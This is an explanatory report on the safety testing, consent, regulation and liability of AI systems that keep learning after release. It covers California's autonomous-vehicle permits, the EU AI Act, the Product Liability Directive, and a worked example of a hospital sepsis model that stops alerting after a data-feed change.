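The experiments measured skill rather than safety. In one, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, one after the other. A model that had the lessons only in its input lost most of its gains, while the version with three transfer stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. In another, the full system correctly answered 48.9% of questions about a passage it had studied but could no longer see, compared with 46.7% for an earlier method and 31.9% for the original model.

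Training the new weights to reproduce the old model's answers might also help preserve refusals. But the model generates the practice examples itself, and if they contain no harmful requests, this training won't teach it to refuse them. The developer would have to add harmful requests to the practice examples as well as to the tests.

The fast parts also change while the model is awake, so the results of a test run during sleep would start to go out of date with the next input. And sleep can be so frequent that a developer could not run 30,000 trials each time. In the paper's example, one part updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, so there are ten transfers for each update of the slower part.

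The developer could instead limit changes in the model's fast parts to a single customer's session, erase them afterwards, and run full tests only before changing the slower parts that all customers share. A fault in the fast parts would then affect only one session, but the model would also forget anything useful it learned in that session unless the developer included it in the next tested update.

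## Who must agree to the risk, and who answers for the harm?

Tests reduce the risk from a system that keeps learning, but some risk remains, and it often falls on people who had no say. Participants in the Oralytics toothbrush trial could refuse to join, but a pedestrian has no such choice about sharing a street with a test car. Many software users have agreed only through a default setting they may never have looked at.

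### What a default setting covers

A programmer with an individual Copilot plan who never opens the settings page has formally agreed to let GitHub train on what she types, even though she never made a decision about it. If GitHub asked users to opt in, their agreement would mean more, but the company would get less data.

A user who opts out keeps her code out of the training data but still receives the retrained model. If other programmers have taught the assistant to turn off certificate checks, it may suggest the same to her. To avoid that risk, she would need the option of staying on a tested, frozen version. The people who use her programs have no setting they can change.

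### Is improving a product research?

In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule protects people who take part in research funded by most federal agencies. An independent board must approve the study and check that the researchers have kept the risks low. Participants normally hear about the risks before they decide whether to join, and they can leave without penalty.

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that uses its own money to improve its product usually falls outside the rule. In 2012 Facebook changed how many emotional posts appeared in the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether the users' own posts would change. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. The journal that published the study later expressed concern, but noted that Facebook,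 as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

There are good reasons to leave ordinary product improvement outside research rules. A company may release a new version to all its users without measuring the effect, so it would be odd to require an ethics review only when it takes the more careful course of releasing the version to 1% of them first and checking for problems. Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. Asking for consent to every small update would also train users to click "agree" without reading.

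This argument is strongest when a sensible developer might have chosen either version and users can easily notice a fault. It is much weaker when a system explores actions that its developer has reason to think are worse, or when the harm is serious and hard to see, as with a chatbot that encourages a gambler. It also doesn't apply to people who are not users. The need for consent should therefore depend more on the size of the risk and who bears it than on whether a company calls its work research.

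### Permits for testing on public roads

Nobody can collect consent from every pedestrian in a city, so a public authority has to decide on their behalf. California adopted new rules for testing and deploying autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, after public comment. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each test phase requires 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. Slow vehicles need only 10,000 miles per phase, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

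These distances provide little statistical evidence of safety. At the human rate, a car would have about 0.2 police-reportable crashes in 50,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous would still have about a 36% chance of completing a phase without a crash.

Much therefore depends on the safety case, which the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The company must explain how it tests for dangerous situations it has not yet identified, and give examples of safety incidents it found and what it did about them. The DMV reviews the case and may consult outside experts.

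Companies must report collisions, miles driven, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must send each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 in serious cases, according to Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*.

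If a company's cars prove unsafe, the DMV can limit the size of its fleet or where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive. It can suspend or revoke the company's permit for repeated or serious violations. The grounds in an earlier version of the rules, the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit*, also included inadequate insurance or other financial cover, and any conduct that made the testing unreasonably risky.

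The DMV can act before anyone is injured. The rules define an "imminent hazard" as a condition that is substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury before an investigation can finish. The DMV applied this term to Waymo's cars when it barred them from freeways.

### The EU AI Act and systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its safety duties on developers of high-risk systems. Such systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment.

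Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also mitigate such feedback loops. This clearly covers a model that wrongly predicts death and then learns from the deaths that follow when doctors stop treatment. It fits the sepsis example less well, because the original model's alerts were accurate, even though they made the records misleading. A court could call the retrained model's outputs biased, but not the original model's.

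Before selling a high-risk system, the developer has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that meets two conditions:

- The developer did not plan for it in the initial assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes its intended purpose.

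For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes from a new assessment if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A hospital model could therefore retrain every month without a new assessment if the original one covered that retraining, much as it could under the FDA's change control plans.

These rules suit periodic retraining better than live updating. A developer can describe in advance how an assistant will learn and set limits on its performance, but cannot list everything customers will teach it. If it learns something outside the plan, someone has to test whether it still complies.

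The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, left these provisions alone but postponed many of the duties:

| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Article 60 on testing in real-world conditions | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15 for sensitive uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

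Article 43 is not in the postponed part of the Act, but an assessment has little to check until the requirements apply.

Systems already on the market get a further grace period. If a developer sold at least one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus does not specify whether learning counts as a design change. If learning does not count, a system could keep learning for years without being subject to Article 15.

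### Consent to real-world testing in Europe

Article 60 lets developers test high-risk systems on people before release, under conditions like those for medical research. An authority must approve the plan, and a test can last six months and be extended once for up to six more. Participants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data. Qualified people must supervise the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

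The Omnibus extended Article 60 to medical devices and some other regulated products, but the article covers only testing before a system goes on the market. Once a hospital has bought the system, the developer can let it learn from patients without asking for their consent under Article 60, although data protection and medical law still apply. The AI Act therefore separates research from product improvement in much the same way as the Common Rule does.

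Cars are mostly outside the Act and come under separate vehicle laws. A new Article 60a lets each country set up its own scheme for testing AI in cars. Such a scheme must require informed consent, but it need not require that people can reverse the system's decisions, which would hardly be possible in a moving car. The Act defines a test subject as someone who participates, so a passenger would have to consent, but a nearby pedestrian probably would not.

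### Liability for what a product learns after sale

Anyone injured despite these rules may seek compensation under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which counts software as a product and covers products first sold or put into use from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

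Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence for software faults if the software is still under the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability just because its model was safe at release. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product.

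Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, harm to private property or the loss of private data. If a coding assistant's bad habit destroys a company's business records, the company has to rely on its contract or other national law.

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven were at an earlier stage, and five had made no known progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. Days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Austria's government had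 not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot use the directive itself against a private company, but courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

### A hospital model that stops warning about some patients

Suppose a German hospital buys a sepsis warning model in January 2027. Every month, software retrains the hospital's copy on local records, runs the developer's automatic tests and installs the new version. In mid-February the hospital moves its dialysis ward to a new laboratory system, and positive blood tests from that ward no longer reach the training data. After retraining, the model predicts almost no sepsis among dialysis patients and stops raising alerts for them. In May a dialysis patient develops sepsis, gets treatment late and loses a foot.

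The developer designed the learning procedure, which counted missing results as good outcomes. It could have tested each new version separately on dialysis patients, or stopped the retraining when one ward's positive results suddenly disappeared. Because it sells to many hospitals, it should expect some of them to change their laboratory systems. The developer could argue in its defence that the hospital broke the data feed without warning, and that privacy rules kept the developer from seeing the records. If developers must pay for every local mistake, they may stop offering models that adapt to local patients.

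The hospital knew about the new laboratory system, and its staff were best placed to notice that alerts from one ward had stopped. Its doctors also have a duty to look for sepsis whether or not a computer warns them. Writing in Mint, a lawyer at the Indian firm Trilegal goes further, comparing AI developers to electricity companies, whose liability ends at the customer's meter. He argues that once a developer has built safeguards that survive further learning, whoever deploys the model should be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they took.

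The comparison with electricity is weak here. A householder can hire an electrician to inspect the wiring, but a hospital cannot see from the weights what its model has learned. Unlike electricity, the model changes according to rules that its supplier wrote. Strict liability might also lead hospitals to give up a model that prevents more harm than it causes.

European law comes closer to holding the developer responsible for the whole loss and letting it recover part of the money from others. Suppose the damages are €500,000 and a court finds the hospital 30% to blame because it was careless. The patient can still collect the full amount from the developer, which may then be able to claim €150,000 from the hospital under national law. A contract between the developer and the hospital can affect how they divide the cost, but not what the patient receives. This seems fair, because the patient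 cannot know whose mistake came first, and the developer chose how the model learns.

The hospital would bear more of the responsibility if it had cut off the developer's updates and retrained the model with its own software. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into use counts as its manufacturer. The AI Act treats such a hospital as the new provider of the system. The Omnibus requires the original developer to help the hospital, for instance by supplying technical documents and information about known weaknesses.

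The patient may still have trouble proving that the missing alert caused her injury. If the hospital's doctors act on 60% of alerts and treatment prevents half of the injuries, the chance that an alert would have saved her foot is only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The directive helps her by requiring courts to presume a causal link when a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. But the developer can challenge this presumption, perhaps with evidence that doctors on the ward ignored most alerts.

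### Records that show when the fault was learned

If the developer has kept every version of the model, an expert can run the patient's data through each one:

| Version | Estimated risk of sepsis | Alert (above 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| January, as sold | 34% | Yes |
| February | 33% | Yes |
| March | 22% | No |
| April | 12% | No |
| May | 9% | No |

The March update introduced the fault. To find the cause, the expert can put the missing blood tests back into the March data and repeat the training. If the estimate returns to about 33%, the broken data feed caused the fault.

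This investigation requires more than the weights:

- The data for each update, in the order the software used them, with the random settings
- The test results for each version, and who or what approved it
- The model's input and estimate for each patient, and what the staff did after an alert
- The dates of changes to the hospital's data systems and alert threshold

Patients normally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The final limit is ten years after the sale, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). A model retrained monthly has 120 versions in ten years, which a developer can easily store, but one retrained every five hours has about 17,500. The developer could save only some of those and recreate the rest from the training data, but the recreated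 versions would not be exact if patients had since had their data deleted.

A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Under the German law, courts can also order third parties, such as the hospital in this case, to disclose evidence, but their refusal does not lead to that presumption.

These rules are less useful if nobody kept the records. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log their operation, but it sets a minimum storage period of only six months. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a patient without logs can ask the court to presume a defect, but she still has to show that a defect is likely. A developer might be better off in court with no version history than with one that reveals its mistake. Lawmakers could remove the incentive to discard these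 records by requiring developers to keep them for as long as patients can sue.
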